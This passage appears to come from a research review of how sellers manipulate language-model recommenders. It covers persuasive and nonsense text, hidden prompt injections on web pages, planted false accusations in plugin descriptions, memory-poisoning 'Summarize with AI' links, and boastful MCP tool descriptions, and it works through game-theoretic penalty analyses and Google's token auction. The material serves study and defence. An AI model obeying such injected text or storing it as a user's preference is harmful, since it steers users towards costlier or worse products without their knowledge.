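Nonsense text developed on an open model can therefore sway commercial models too, about a third of the time. Readable arguments work much better, which is a problem for platforms because they are harder to spot than nonsense. When Jin and colleagues asked 20 people to judge samples, the participants identified 98.5% of the nonsense strings as manipulated but only 18.4% of the readable reviews. They also wrongly suspected 12% of the ordinary descriptions.

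The reviews are fabricated, since a language model wrote them, not customers. They would fail Martinez's requirement that a reader be able to verify a page's reviews. The reasoning could be accurate, and a good argument for a product might help the user, but the success rate does not distinguish sound arguments from invented ones.

### Plain rewriting mostly fails

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sellers can get similar results with ordinary editing, using nine methods on about 16,000 documents. Seven methods came from the original GEO experiment, including a more authoritative tone, added statistics and simpler language. Of the two new methods, one combined those seven and the other put a summary for language models at the top of the page. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the documents. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku then recommended products or answered questions,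 and the researchers measured how many places earlier the model cited a document after the rewrite.

With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement, all in product recommendations. The summary raised retail products by an average of 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and the combined rewrite raised retail products by 0.18. With Haiku, no method produced a statistically significant improvement, and every method lowered the average rank of retail products.

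Moving a document to the top of the list that the model reads did far more, without any change to its text. These are the average gains with GPT-4o-mini:

| Subject | Best rewriting method (places) | First position in the model's input (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Retail products | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Video games | 0.24 | 1.89 |
| Books | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| Web questions | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| News | 0.00 | 0.70 |
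| Debates | 0.32 | 1.54 |

The founding experiment had found better results for some of the same methods, including adding statistics, which increased a source's share of the answer. In C-SEO Bench, adding statistics moved documents down by 0.53 places for web questions and 0.80 for debates. Puerto and colleagues attributed the difference to measurement. A source's share of the answer depends partly on how many words the model writes about it, so the share can rise even if the model cites the source no earlier. Which measure is better for a seller depends on the placement. A longer discussion may be useful in an essay on home insulation, but the order probably matters more in a list of five keyboards.

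Puerto and colleagues also tested the two most successful methods with increasing numbers of sellers using them, from one to ten. Their average gain fell steadily and approached zero when all ten sellers used the method, since ten products can't all move up the same list.

Sellers can still have a reason to optimise when the average gain falls, as a simplified model shows. Suppose that an optimised product gains an average of 0.04 places against each rival that hasn't optimised, and that the rival loses the same amount. If only one of ten sellers optimises, it gains 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 places, which matches the best retail result. If five do, each gains 0.20 places and each of the others loses 0.20. If all ten do, nobody gains. But however many others have optimised, a seller improves its own position by 0.36 places by doing the same. The last one to optimise goes from a loss of 0.36 to zero.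 All ten could therefore end up paying for rewrites that leave their rankings unchanged.

### Why the results differ

Jin and colleagues and Puerto and colleagues both gave the model a fixed set of documents, so retrieval does not explain the gap between a first-place rate of 80% and almost no effect. Kumar and Lakkaraju also used fixed documents. Of the four groups, only Ho and colleagues ran a retrieval system that responded to the new text, and their gains were small. The other three experiments skip retrieval, so they probably overstate how often edited text reaches a user.

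The two groups also agree that a document's position in the model's input has a large effect. Jin and colleagues describe it with the formula

log P(the product at position k comes first) = f(text, query) − λk + c

where f is the strength of the product's text in the model's eyes, λ is a penalty for each place down the list and c is a constant. To have the same chance as the product at the top, the one in tenth place needs an f that is higher by 9λ. If λ were 0.5, two products with equally strong text in those positions would differ by a factor of about 90 in their chance of coming first. Plain rewriting seems to raise f only slightly, while the reasoning and reviews raise it enough to overcome the penalty.

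Starting positions account for some of the gap. Jin and colleagues always started with the product in last place, which has the most room to rise, whereas Puerto and colleagues chose their targets at random. But those targets also had room to rise, since retail products gained 2.77 places when Puerto and colleagues just moved them to the top of the input.

The 80% figure is for a seller whose nine rivals do nothing. If several sellers rewrite their text, only one can come first. Jin and colleagues also ran a contest in which three products near the top of the list each carried a different kind of text. When GPT-4o received the review first, the reasoning second and the string third, the product with the review won 75% of the time. When the review and the reasoning swapped places, it won only 30% of the time. Between two sellers with good promotional text, the input order largely decided the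 winner.

The two sets of results above for a single optimising seller still differ in the kind of text and how the researchers chose it. The plain methods rewrite a page once, without knowing what the user will ask or seeing any ranking. The other procedure starts from a known request and a known set of rivals, tests each draft on the target model and revises it if it fails. Real sellers can guess common requests and run such tests, but they can't be sure which nine rivals will appear or in what order. Kumar and Lakkaraju's first search shows how badly text can do when the list changes, although readable text may be less affected than gibberish.

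These experiments don't separate the effect of persuasive or false content from the effect of repeated testing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Humanity's Last Choice* that researchers may credit a better algorithm with a gain that came from greater freedom to edit, for example when one method may only append a short sequence and another may rewrite the whole page. They propose that benchmarks specify which part of a source a method may change, what kind of edit it may make, what signal the edit targets, and whether the edited source has to pass through retrieval. A direct test would be to give honest rewriting the same repeated feedback as the fabricated reviews, on the same product lists.

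Until someone runs that experiment, the most plausible reading is that general advice about page style does little for a product's rank, but that a seller can raise it a great deal by testing persuasive text against the model for a predictable request.

### What a change in rank means for the user

The coffee machines are the clearest case of harm. The user asked for something affordable, and Llama-2 put a $199 machine first and called it "relatively inexpensive", although the list included machines at $29, $59 and $89. Kumar and Lakkaraju acknowledge that a user who sees the price may ignore the advice. Manipulation that promotes the QuickBrew Express is harder to notice, because an $89 machine looks like a reasonable suggestion. But Llama-2 already ranked it second without the added text, so a user who buys it may lose very little.

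We don't know which of the ten Amazon products was best for the user. The last result in a search may be an excellent product from an obscure company, and Jin and colleagues present their method partly as a way to make small businesses visible. The models' original answers are also a poor standard of quality, since they mostly repeated Amazon's order.

Even so, corrections can account for only a small part of the effect. Suppose Amazon's order contained no information about what suits the user. The last product would then be the best of the ten in 10% of lists, so a method that puts it first in 80% of lists must promote something other than the best product in at least 70% of lists. If Amazon's order is at all informative, that share is higher. The harm from these mistakes depends on how much the products differ. The user loses almost nothing if they are ten nearly identical phone cables,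 but a wrong choice among ten child car seats could be serious.

A small average effect on rank can also hide changes that matter to individual users. In C-SEO Bench, 61% of retail products kept their rank with the summary for language models, while 26.2% rose and 12.8% fell. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because models' answers vary. Others may have improved the recommendation, if the summary made a relevant feature easier to find.

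Wen and colleagues therefore want evaluations to report both how much more visible the edited source became and how well the system did the user's task before and after the edit. Measuring task performance requires evidence, such as verified product specifications, that is independent of the edited text. They point to SafeGEO, a benchmark that fixes each product's attributes and its value to the user in advance. For the coffee machines, a tester could similarly count how often the first recommendation costs less than $100, with and without the added text.

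## Attacks on live assistants, and what happens when every seller attacks

The experiments with coffee machines and Amazon listings ran on systems the researchers assembled themselves, but Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested systems that the public was using. In the first half of 2024, they put up web pages for invented products and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity, two assistants that search the web before answering, to choose among them. They also wrote competing plugins and let GPT-4 and Claude 3 decide which to use.

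In a preference manipulation attack, the owner of a page or plugin writes text that makes the model favour that page or plugin over its competitors. The text is often a prompt injection, meaning text placed in material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. But it can also consist only of claims.

### Invented cameras in Bing Copilot

Nestaas and colleagues described invented cameras, books and news outlets on 50 pages of their own website. Some pages had only an ordinary description. Others also included instructions, sometimes invisible to human visitors, for the model to recommend only that product. The researchers used simple injections from earlier work and did not search for the strongest one.

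New pages rank too low to appear in an ordinary search, so the requests named the products and the website. One request listed three real cameras and four invented ones and asked for a recommendation. This approach kept the fake products out of other people's searches, but few real users would phrase a question that way.

Adding a few words addressed to the model raised the rate at which Bing recommended the invented cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. (One answer can recommend several cameras, so the rates don't add up to 100%.)

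The 34.0% is probably too low as a baseline. Every condition in the experiment included at least one attack, so the figure seems to come from invented cameras that lacked the added text but appeared in the same searches as a camera that had it. An attack also makes the other cameras in a search less likely to be recommended. In a simpler test with two invented cameras, Bing always recommended both when neither had the added text. When one had it, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other. Bing was already recommending that camera every time, so the whole effect came from Bing recommending the other one less often.

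Ordinary search spam can't easily do this. A page stuffed with keywords moves up and pushes others down a place, but it doesn't change how the search engine evaluates them. A language model reads all the retrieved pages together, so a claim on one page that another is untrustworthy can influence how the model judges the other page.

### Does it work when nobody names the page?

Nestaas and colleagues checked this with two real pages they controlled, their laboratory's website and its page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Both ranked in the top five for the lab's name. They added a footnote to the GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab, then asked the assistants about the lab without mentioning GitHub.

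The model repeated the claim every time it read the page, which was 8 times with Perplexity's default model, 8 with GPT-4o and 7 with Claude 3 Opus. Bing Copilot did much the same in all 5 trials, though in its own words. GPT-4o never cited the lab's official website, and Perplexity's default model left it out 7 times. Claude cited the site in 5 of 7 answers, but in 4 of those it warned the user against it. The samples are very small, and a question about one laboratory is easier to manipulate than a search for the best camera, where hundreds of pages compete.

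An assistant may consider pages that rank outside the top search results. In the preprint of their paper, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) looked up popular search terms from 2023 and recorded which pages Bing Copilot read. In half the searches, it read at least one page below Bing's top ten, which few people would have clicked on.

The text doesn't have to be on the seller's own page. In another test, one news page carried an injection that promoted a different, invented newspaper and included an instruction to leave out the rest. With Bing this succeeded at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks on product recommendations. In 80% of the successes, Bing's answer did not mention the page that carried the injection, so a seller who used this method could plausibly deny involvement.

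### Plugins, and how long the results last

For the plugin tests, the researchers wrote several tools that claimed to fetch news, some from a single source such as the BBC or CNN and one from many sources. Besides the 7.2-fold increase that Martinez cites, some attacks raised a plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90%.

Describing a plugin as an excellent source worked no better than describing it plainly. Nestaas and colleagues succeeded instead with wildly exaggerated claims, including false accusations of serious crimes against the companies behind the other plugins. The example they print also ends by telling the model to use only the attacker's plugin, but they report that such claims can work without an explicit instruction. A defence that looks for instructions might then miss these claims.

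All these numbers come from the systems of early 2024. The researchers told the affected companies in March of that year, and Microsoft then changed Bing to mitigate the attacks. On 11 April 2024, Bing Copilot also switched from reading at most 400 characters from one test page per search to reading thousands of characters from several pages, and the same code then gave different results. The 59.4% figure is therefore not a forecast for an assistant in 2026, although the underlying weakness, that models can't reliably tell data from instructions, was not specific to Bing.

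### Four sellers, and one attack after another

If an attack helps one seller, competitors have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing to choose among four invented cameras and Perplexity to choose among four invented books, and raised the number of pages containing an attack from zero to four.

They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had held back. Attackers did better than honest rivals, but when all four sellers attacked, each got fewer recommendations than when none did. The plain rewrites in C-SEO Bench also stopped helping once everyone used them, but there the changes in rank cancelled out. When every seller attacks, the total number of recommendations falls, because a model given several conflicting demands may recommend fewer products or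 none.

Their charts label each additional attack with a number, apparently the change in a seller's own recommendation rate when it gives up honesty and joins in:

| System | No rival attacks yet | One does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 0.00 | +0.32 | +0.28 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity, default model | 0.00 | +0.26 | +0.41 | −0.05 |
| Perplexity, Mistral Large | +0.18 | +0.29 | +0.28 | −0.32 |
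| Perplexity, Claude 3 Opus | −0.05 | +0.17 | −0.07 | −0.99 |

If that reading is right, this is not quite a prisoner's dilemma. In all four systems, the last honest seller loses recommendations by joining the attack. With Claude 3 Opus it loses nearly all of them, which fits the researchers' remark that this model often refused to recommend anything after several attacks. The first attacker mostly gains nothing either, at least in its own recommendation rate. Nestaas and colleagues say that a seller always has an incentive to attack because this raises its rate "over competitors'", which is a claim about its position relative to other sellers.

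Relative position does matter to a seller, since most people buy one camera. So it helps to translate recommendations into sales.

### A payoff table for two sellers

In the test with two cameras, suppose that 100 shoppers each buy one camera that Bing recommends. If Bing recommends both, the shoppers split evenly between them.

When neither seller attacks, Bing recommends both cameras to everyone and each seller makes 50 sales. When only A attacks, we assume that Bing still recommends A to everyone. With the ratio of 2.5, it then recommends B to 40 shoppers. A sells to the 60 who see only its camera and to half of the other 40, for a total of 80 sales, and B makes 20.

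The paper has no figure for two cameras that both attack, so I assume that in that case Bing gives 30 shoppers no usable recommendation and the other 70 split evenly. Each cell lists A's sales first, then B's.

| | B stays honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A attacks** | 80, 20 | 35, 35 |

A sells 30 more cameras by attacking if B stays honest, and 15 more if B attacks too. The same is true for B, so both attack, and each sells 35 cameras instead of the 50 it would have sold had both stayed honest. According to a caption in the paper, the attack "nearly doubles" A's relative presence. Using a ratio of 2 instead of 2.5 changes the 80 and 20 to 75 and 25, but each seller still gains by attacking.

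The assumed 35 matters more. If the assistant recommended nothing when both sellers attacked, neither would sell anything, and a seller facing an attacker would do better to stay honest and keep its 20 sales. Attacking back breaks even if the assistant still recommends a camera to 40 of the 100 shoppers. Below that, we would expect one seller to attack and the other to stay honest. Refusing to answer when the pages look suspicious can therefore deter the second seller from attacking, but it doesn't deter the first.

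### What penalty would make honesty pay?

Suppose the platform catches an attack with probability q and imposes a penalty worth F sales. Attacking an honest rival gains 30 sales, so honesty pays when

q × F > 30

A seller gains only 15 from attacking when its rival also attacks. An expected penalty of 20 would therefore deter the second attacker but not the first, so the platform has to set the expected penalty above the first attacker's gain.

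| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed (sales) | In rounds of honest business (50 sales each) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 12 |
| 10% | 300 | 6 |
| 50% | 60 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 33 | 0.7 |

How a platform penalises sellers matters as much as how often it catches them. The mildest response is to delete the offending text and otherwise treat the seller like any other. A caught attacker then makes its normal 50 sales and an uncaught one makes 80, so attacking never lowers a seller's expected sales. Even at 90% detection, the attacker expects 53 sales. Filtering alone therefore can't deter attacks unless writing one costs more than the extra sales earn.

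Dropping the product from the answer is much stronger. The attacker then expects 80 × (1 − q) sales against an honest rival, which falls below 50 once q passes 37.5%. If the platform rarely catches attackers, it has to suspend them for longer. At 10% detection, the suspension would have to last more than six rounds.

Long suspensions are harsh on sellers that the platform wrongly accuses. If it flags honest sellers with probability f, they also risk the penalty, and the condition becomes (q − f) × F > 30. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector for persuasive product text that catches 89.6% of one type of attack and flags 1.2% of honest listings. At those rates, a penalty of 34 sales would be enough, and an honest seller would lose 0.4 sales per round on average. With q at 10% and f at 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 600 sales, and an honest seller would lose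 more than 30 sales per round on average.

The platform must also decide whom to punish. The newspaper test showed that text on one page can promote something on another. If the platform penalises only the page that carries the text, a seller can use a page it doesn't mind losing. But penalising whoever benefits lets a seller plant a crude attack in favour of a competitor to get that competitor removed. Nestaas and colleagues mention that this is also possible in ordinary search. Ideally, the platform would establish who wrote the text, which is easier for an ad account or a plugin than for an anonymous web page.

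### Can sellers restrain each other?

Sellers compete in the same searches day after day, so one might choose not to attack today for fear that a rival will retaliate tomorrow. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models this with two content providers who decide in every round whether to attack. Each attack has a cost and may fail. If both providers' attacks succeed in the same round, users lose trust and the market shrinks.

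In such a model each seller can stay honest until the other attacks, and then attack forever. An attacker wins a one-off gain G and loses L in every later round. Let δ be the value today of a sale made one round later, so that δ near 1 means a patient seller. Honesty holds if

δ ≥ G / (G + L)

If attacks are free, the payoffs in the table give G = 30 and L = 15, so a sale in the next round must be worth at least two thirds of a sale now. Hu also finds that patience and high attack costs help keep sellers honest.

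He also finds that a defence which makes attacks fail more often can encourage them. The payoff table gives the same result if an attack costs 3 sales per round, each attack succeeds independently with the same probability, and a failed attack changes nothing.

| Attacks succeed | One-off gain (G) | Loss in each later round (L) | Patience needed (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 | 18 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 12 | 6.75 | 0.64 |
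| 20% | 3 | 3.6 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0 | 3.15 | 0 |

Halving the success rate cuts the chance that both attacks succeed to a quarter of what it was. The damage from a lasting war therefore shrinks faster than the gain from starting one, so the threat of retaliation deters sellers less. In this example, a defence has to push the success rate below one third before honesty becomes easier to sustain than it was with no defence. Hu calls the ranges in which capping the success rate achieves little "futile defense regions".

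Weak defences are still useful, because at a 50% success rate users see fewer manipulated answers even if both sellers attack. But a platform that can only halve the success rate shouldn't expect sellers to stop attacking.

Hu assumes that each seller can see whether the other attacked, but acknowledges that real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic. Because text can be hidden and answers vary from run to run, a seller whose recommendations drop can't tell an attack from bad luck. Mutual restraint therefore seems unlikely to prevent many attacks in practice, especially with more than two sellers.

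### What still gets through, and who is trying it

Nestaas and colleagues left open how an attacker would get its page into the search results. Search engines have long removed pages that use old tricks such as keyword stuffing and networks of fake links. Li and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2026) measured deployed systems and found that this filtering still works in search engines with a language model attached, but that text aimed at the model that writes the answer remains effective.

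This makes sense, because the two steps test for different things. A spam filter won't catch a well-written page on an established site, even if the page includes a paragraph aimed at the model. If this is right, ordinary companies with good websites are the sellers best placed to manipulate an assistant.

In a security report of 10 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) describes such companies putting a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Assistants that keep a memory between conversations may store this instruction as if it were the user's preference.

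Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts in links sent by email. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts contained a full sales pitch for the assistant to save to its memory. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

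The report counts attempts and has no figures for how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time. The report's example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions based on a compromised recommendation is hypothetical. The count of 31 companies is probably too low, because a search of email links would miss buttons that nobody emailed.

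Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It lists filters for known injection patterns, a separation between the user's instructions and outside content, continuous monitoring, and settings where users can view and delete what the assistant remembers. Separating the user's instructions from outside content seems the least suited to this attack, because the attacking company's text arrives in the box where the user normally types. Asking the user to confirm before a prefilled request can change the assistant's memory would probably help more.

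These protections delete the text but don't penalize the seller, so in the payoff table a failed attack leaves the seller no worse off than before. Microsoft did not publish the companies' names or report any penalty. Installing a free tool costs almost nothing, and one success could influence many later conversations, so an attack may be worthwhile even if its chance of success is small. Penalties would be easier to apply here than against anonymous pages, because the link names the business it promotes.

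### Choosing among tools

Many assistants now connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A developer publishes a server with one or more tools. When a user makes a request, the model receives the names and descriptions of all the tools the user has installed and picks one, without seeing how the tools work inside. Some servers charge for use, so their owners compete to be picked, much as advertisers do.

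*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what a server's owner can gain by editing its name and description, using eight kinds of server and five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the model chose the manipulated server over similar ones. Adding crude self-praise to the name or description raised this rate to 100% in most settings, though each figure is based on ten requests per type of server.

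Crude praise had not helped the news plugins in 2024. The models differ, but the kind of choice they faced may matter more. A model choosing between the BBC and a service that collects news from many outlets has real reasons to prefer one. When several weather tools do the same job, a boast can determine which one the model picks, because almost nothing else distinguishes them.

Users and the sites that list MCP servers can read the descriptions and easily spot boasting. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions in the style of conventional advertising, for instance with an appeal to expert opinion or emotion, and then revise them to look less suspicious. They asked five language models and three people to judge the results. The rewritten descriptions aroused less suspicion and still won most of the time.

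Wang and colleagues estimate that such attacks could bring in more than $200,000 a year in unfair gains among web search servers alone, though this figure is calculated rather than measured from actual losses. A user steered to one of several equally good, equally priced tools loses nothing. But if the model picks a paid server when a free one would have done, the user pays unnecessarily for every request, and probably won't notice, because people rarely check which tool an assistant used.

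Other researchers, including Shi and colleagues (cited by Wang and colleagues), have attacked systems that first shortlist tools by comparing their descriptions with the request, then have the model choose from the shortlist. A tool's description has to get it shortlisted and then chosen, as an ad's does in LERA.

Listing sites have one advantage over web search engines because they receive each tool's description before any user installs it. They could require developers to fill in a fixed form covering inputs, outputs, price and data source, and generate the description from it. This would leave developers little room to boast, but they could still lie on the form. The developer of a better tool would also need some other way to show that it is better, such as its record of completed requests.

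## Google's token auction: bidders who submit their own language model

A seller that rewrites a product page or tool description has to guess how someone else's model will react. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes an auction in which each advertiser submits its own language model and a single number as its bid, and the auction blends the models' outputs into one ad. Paul Dütting, Vahab Mirrokni, Renato Paes Leme, Haifeng Xu and Song Zuo did the work at Google.

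The ad fills a space that the platform reserves for commercial content, such as a box on a web page or in a chatbot's window. A language model can write one ad for two companies, such as an airline that flies to Hawaii and a resort on the islands, and the researchers wanted the bids to decide how prominent each company is. A simpler auction would let the highest bidder write whatever it liked in the space. In *Mechanism design for large language models*, a Google blog post about the work, Duetting and Zuo (2025) call their examples hypothetical and say that they are not announcing any change to Google Ads.

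### How several models write one ad

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. In the token auction, every bidder's model supplies its probabilities for the next token of the same unfinished text. The auction combines them, giving more weight to higher bids, then draws the next token from the combined probabilities and charges the bidders for that step.

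Feizi and colleagues objected early on that the token auction requires a lot of communication. With three bidders and an ad of 30 tokens, it needs 90 sets of probabilities. In their own design, an advertiser bids only on the finished answer.

Duetting and Zuo give a small example. The text so far is "Mechanism Design for", and the next token is either "Large" or "Generative".

| Bidder | Probability of "Large" | Probability of "Generative" | Bid |
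|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 2 |

One way to combine them is linear aggregation, which averages the probabilities, weighting each by its bid. "Large" then has a probability of (1 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.0 + 2 × 0)/5 = 0.56.

### What a higher bid should buy

Auction theory usually starts from the value a bidder puts on each outcome. A language model supplies only the probabilities it would use if it were writing alone, so Dütting and colleagues assume very little about what bidders want. Suppose a bidder's model gives two tokens 60% and 40%. We can't tell whether the bidder would prefer a mix of 50/50 or 80/20, because 80/20 is further from 60/40 but gives more to the token the model rates higher. The bidder should prefer 70/30 to 80/20, though, because both give that token too much and 70/30 is closer to 60/40. In general, a bidder prefers one mix to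 another if, for every token, its probability is on the same side of the bidder's own as the other mix's and at least as close. Many pairs of mixes can't be ranked by this rule.

The researchers then ask for two incentive properties:

- Payment monotonicity: if a bidder compares two bids it could make, the one that costs more is the one that gives it the better mix.
- Consistent aggregation: if one bid gives a bidder a strictly better mix than another against some set of rival bids, it never does worse than the other against any other set.

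Without the first, a bidder could look for a bid that gets it a better mix for less money. Without the second, it would need to know its rivals' bids before it could decide whether to bid high or low.

Dütting and colleagues prove that any auction with both properties is equivalent, after relabelling the bids, to one with a monotone aggregation rule. Under such a rule, raising a bid never gives the bidder a mix it likes less, whatever the others bid. A designer who wants both properties therefore needs to consider only monotone rules.

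### Linear and log-linear mixing

Linear aggregation is monotone, because a higher bid pulls every token's probability straight towards the bidder's own. The researchers also study log-linear aggregation, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

ln q(t) = Σ bᵢ ln pᵢ(t) / Σ bᵢ − C

Here q(t) is the combined probability of token t, pᵢ(t) is bidder i's probability for it, bᵢ is the bid, and C is a constant that makes the combined probabilities add up to one. Both rules are based on steps in how language models are trained. Retraining a single model on all the bidders' data in proportion to their bids would produce the linear mix, and training it on a weighted average of their reward functions would produce the log-linear mix.

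Log-linear aggregation is not monotone. In the paper's counterexample, two bidders both want the first of three tokens to have probability 0.5, but they disagree about the other two (0.4 and 0.1 for one bidder, 0.1 and 0.4 for the other). With equal bids, the first token's probability becomes 5/9, about 0.56, which neither wants. A bidder that raises its bid from zero therefore moves the disputed tokens closer to the probabilities it wants and the agreed one further away. Since the bidder can't rank the mixes that its own bids produce, no payment rule can satisfy payment monotonicity, and the second-price rule described below isn't available either. Dütting and colleagues still consider log-linear mixing reasonable for bidders whose preferences match the training formula behind it.

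Multiplying probabilities also gives each bidder a near-veto over any word. Google's example has no log-linear answer because bidder 3 gives "Large" a probability of zero and bidder 2 gives "Generative" zero, so both products are zero. Real models rarely output exact zeros, but a very small number has nearly the same effect. Suppose two rivals with equal bids each give their own brand name 0.9 and the other's 0.1. Both rules then give each name 0.5. If the first bidder exaggerates to 0.99 and 0.01, its name rises to 0.545 under linear mixing and to 0.77 under log-linear mixing. A platform that doubts its bidders' honesty therefore has a good reason to choose the linear rule.

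### The second-price rule

A second-price auction ordinarily charges the winner the least they could have bid and still won. The token auction has no single winner at each step, so Dütting and colleagues needed a new way to define this charge.

The auction fixes the random draw first. If its rule is monotone, it can provably use the draw so that each bidder faces only two possible tokens. One appears if the bidder's bid is below some threshold, and the other, which its model would make more likely, appears if the bid reaches the threshold. The bidder pays the threshold if its bid changed the token and nothing otherwise.

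In Google's example, "Large" would have a probability of 0.50 if bidder 1 bid zero, and its bid of 1 raises this to 0.56. Picture the draw as a number between 0 and 1, with "Large" appearing when the number is no higher than the combined probability. A draw of 0.30 gives "Large" anyway, so bidder 1 pays nothing. With a draw of 0.53 it gets "Large" only because it bid, and since a bid of 0.44 would have been enough, it pays 0.44. Averaged over all draws, a bidder that bids b expects to pay

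z(b) = ∫₀ᵇ [Q(b) − Q(b′)] db′

where Q is the combined probability of the tokens that the bidder wants more of. (The proposition in the paper prints the difference with the sign reversed, but the proof gives this version.) For bidder 1, Q(b) = (2 + 0.8b)/(4 + b), and the expected payment comes to about 0.028.

### What happens if a bidder exaggerates

Neither the post nor the paper covers a bidder who submits a false model, but the example can be extended to include one. Suppose bidder 1 truly wants "Large" to have a probability of 0.8 but claims 1.0, at the same bid. The mix moves from 0.56 to (1 + 2 + 0)/5 = 0.60. Both values are below 0.8 and 0.60 is closer, so bidder 1 strictly prefers it under the paper's definition.

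Whether lying benefits a bidder depends on the payment rule. Duetting and Zuo mention a possible rule under which bidders pay what they bid. Bidder 1 would then pay 1 whether or not it lied, so lying would cost it nothing. Under the second-price rule, lying costs it something. The table assumes that bidder 1 values each percentage point of movement towards 0.8 at 0.01, in the same units as the bids, which makes 1 its best bid if it submits its model honestly. The gain is measured from the 0.50 it would get by bidding nothing.

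| Bidder 1 claims | Bid | Probability of "Large" | Expected payment | Gain minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| 1.0 (false) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.046 | 0.054 |
| 0.8 (true) | 2 | 0.60 | 0.087 | 0.013 |

The false model raises bidder 1's profit by two thirds. Bidder 1 could also have reached 0.60 by doubling its bid and submitting its true model, but it would have paid nearly twice as much as with the false model and been worse off than if it had bid 1 with its true model.

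The payment rule fails to deter the lie because it calculates the payment as if the submitted model were truthful. Under linear mixing, a bidder moves the mix by its share of the total bids, times the gap between its claimed probability and its rivals' average. Bidder 1's bid is a fifth of the total, so when the lie widens its gap from 0.3 to 0.5, it moves the mix by 10 percentage points instead of 6. Its payment grows in the same proportion, so each point costs as much as before, but raising the bid would make each point more expensive.

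A bidder can exaggerate too much. If bidder 1 bid more than 6 against rivals who bid 4 in total, claiming 1.0 would push "Large" past the 0.8 it prefers. A smaller exaggeration would still help, because a truthful report always leaves the average short of the bidder's preference when its rivals want something else.

When all bidders exaggerate their preferences, their gains can cancel out while the ad gets worse. Suppose two bidders with equal bids each want their own brand name half the time and a neutral word the other half. If both submit models that match these preferences, the neutral word gets a 50% probability and each brand gets 25%. If both care mainly about their names and submit models that always choose them, each brand gets 50% and the neutral word disappears. Neither brand gains on the other, and the ad is more likely to name a brand.

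### Why the researchers assumed honest models

Dütting and colleagues explicitly assume that bidders may choose their bids strategically but submit truthful, publicly known models. They think it "implausible or at least impractical" for an advertiser to steer the whole text in its favor by manipulating token probabilities, because the inner workings of language models are opaque and the models don't plan ahead. They repeat this in the 2025 *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)*. They also need the assumption for a practical reason, since an auction has no basis for combining bidders' preferences without information about them.

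No bidder would have to work out by hand how a change at the seventh token will affect the twentieth, though the argument is plausible for one that tries. In the researchers' demonstrations, each advertiser's "model" is a single shared model plus a short prompt, so an advertiser can change thousands of probabilities by editing a sentence. It could compare the resulting ads and keep the prompt that works best, much as Jin and colleagues did with product descriptions. It could also fine-tune its model on pushier ads, or sharpen the model's probabilities, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely throughout the text. Sharpening requires no understanding of the text. For example, squaring bidder 1's probabilities and rescaling them turns 0.8 into 0.94 and moves the mix from 0.56 to 0.59.

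More fundamentally, it's unclear what would make a bidder's model truthful. The profit an advertiser makes from a click exists whether or not anyone runs an auction, but a resort has no probability for the word "Large" until somebody builds its model. If the resort trains a model that names it in every sentence, a platform can't easily tell whether the model misstates the resort's preferences or expresses them.

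The example above shows that the auction doesn't guarantee honesty, but it covers only one token. A mix that helps a bidder at one step could lead to a worse sentence later. Dütting and colleagues ran no tests with bidders that alter their models, and nobody has shown how much a real advertiser would gain over a whole ad.

Other theoretical work supports the example. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) examines several groups whose preferences jointly shape the training of one model. Without payments, a group can usually do better by misreporting, for instance by understating how much it likes an outcome so that the model produces its favourites more often. More recent experiments start from the assumption that models will misreport. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), six language-model agents compete for two places, and in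 one condition each chooses what confidence to report after receiving its rivals' reports and a description of the selection rule.

### The Hawaii demonstrations

Dütting and colleagues tried both mixing rules on a customised version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which let them read the token probabilities. One prompt asked for a one-sentence ad for a flight to Hawaii with "Alpha Airlines", and the other for a holiday at "Beta Resort". They varied Alpha's share of the total bids and printed one ad for each setting.

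| Alpha's share of the bids | Linear mix names | Log-linear mix names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha | Alpha |
| 0.75 | both | Alpha |
| 0.6 | both | Alpha |
| 0.55 | both | Alpha |
| 0.5 | both | both |
| 0.45 | both | both |
| 0.4 | both | Beta |
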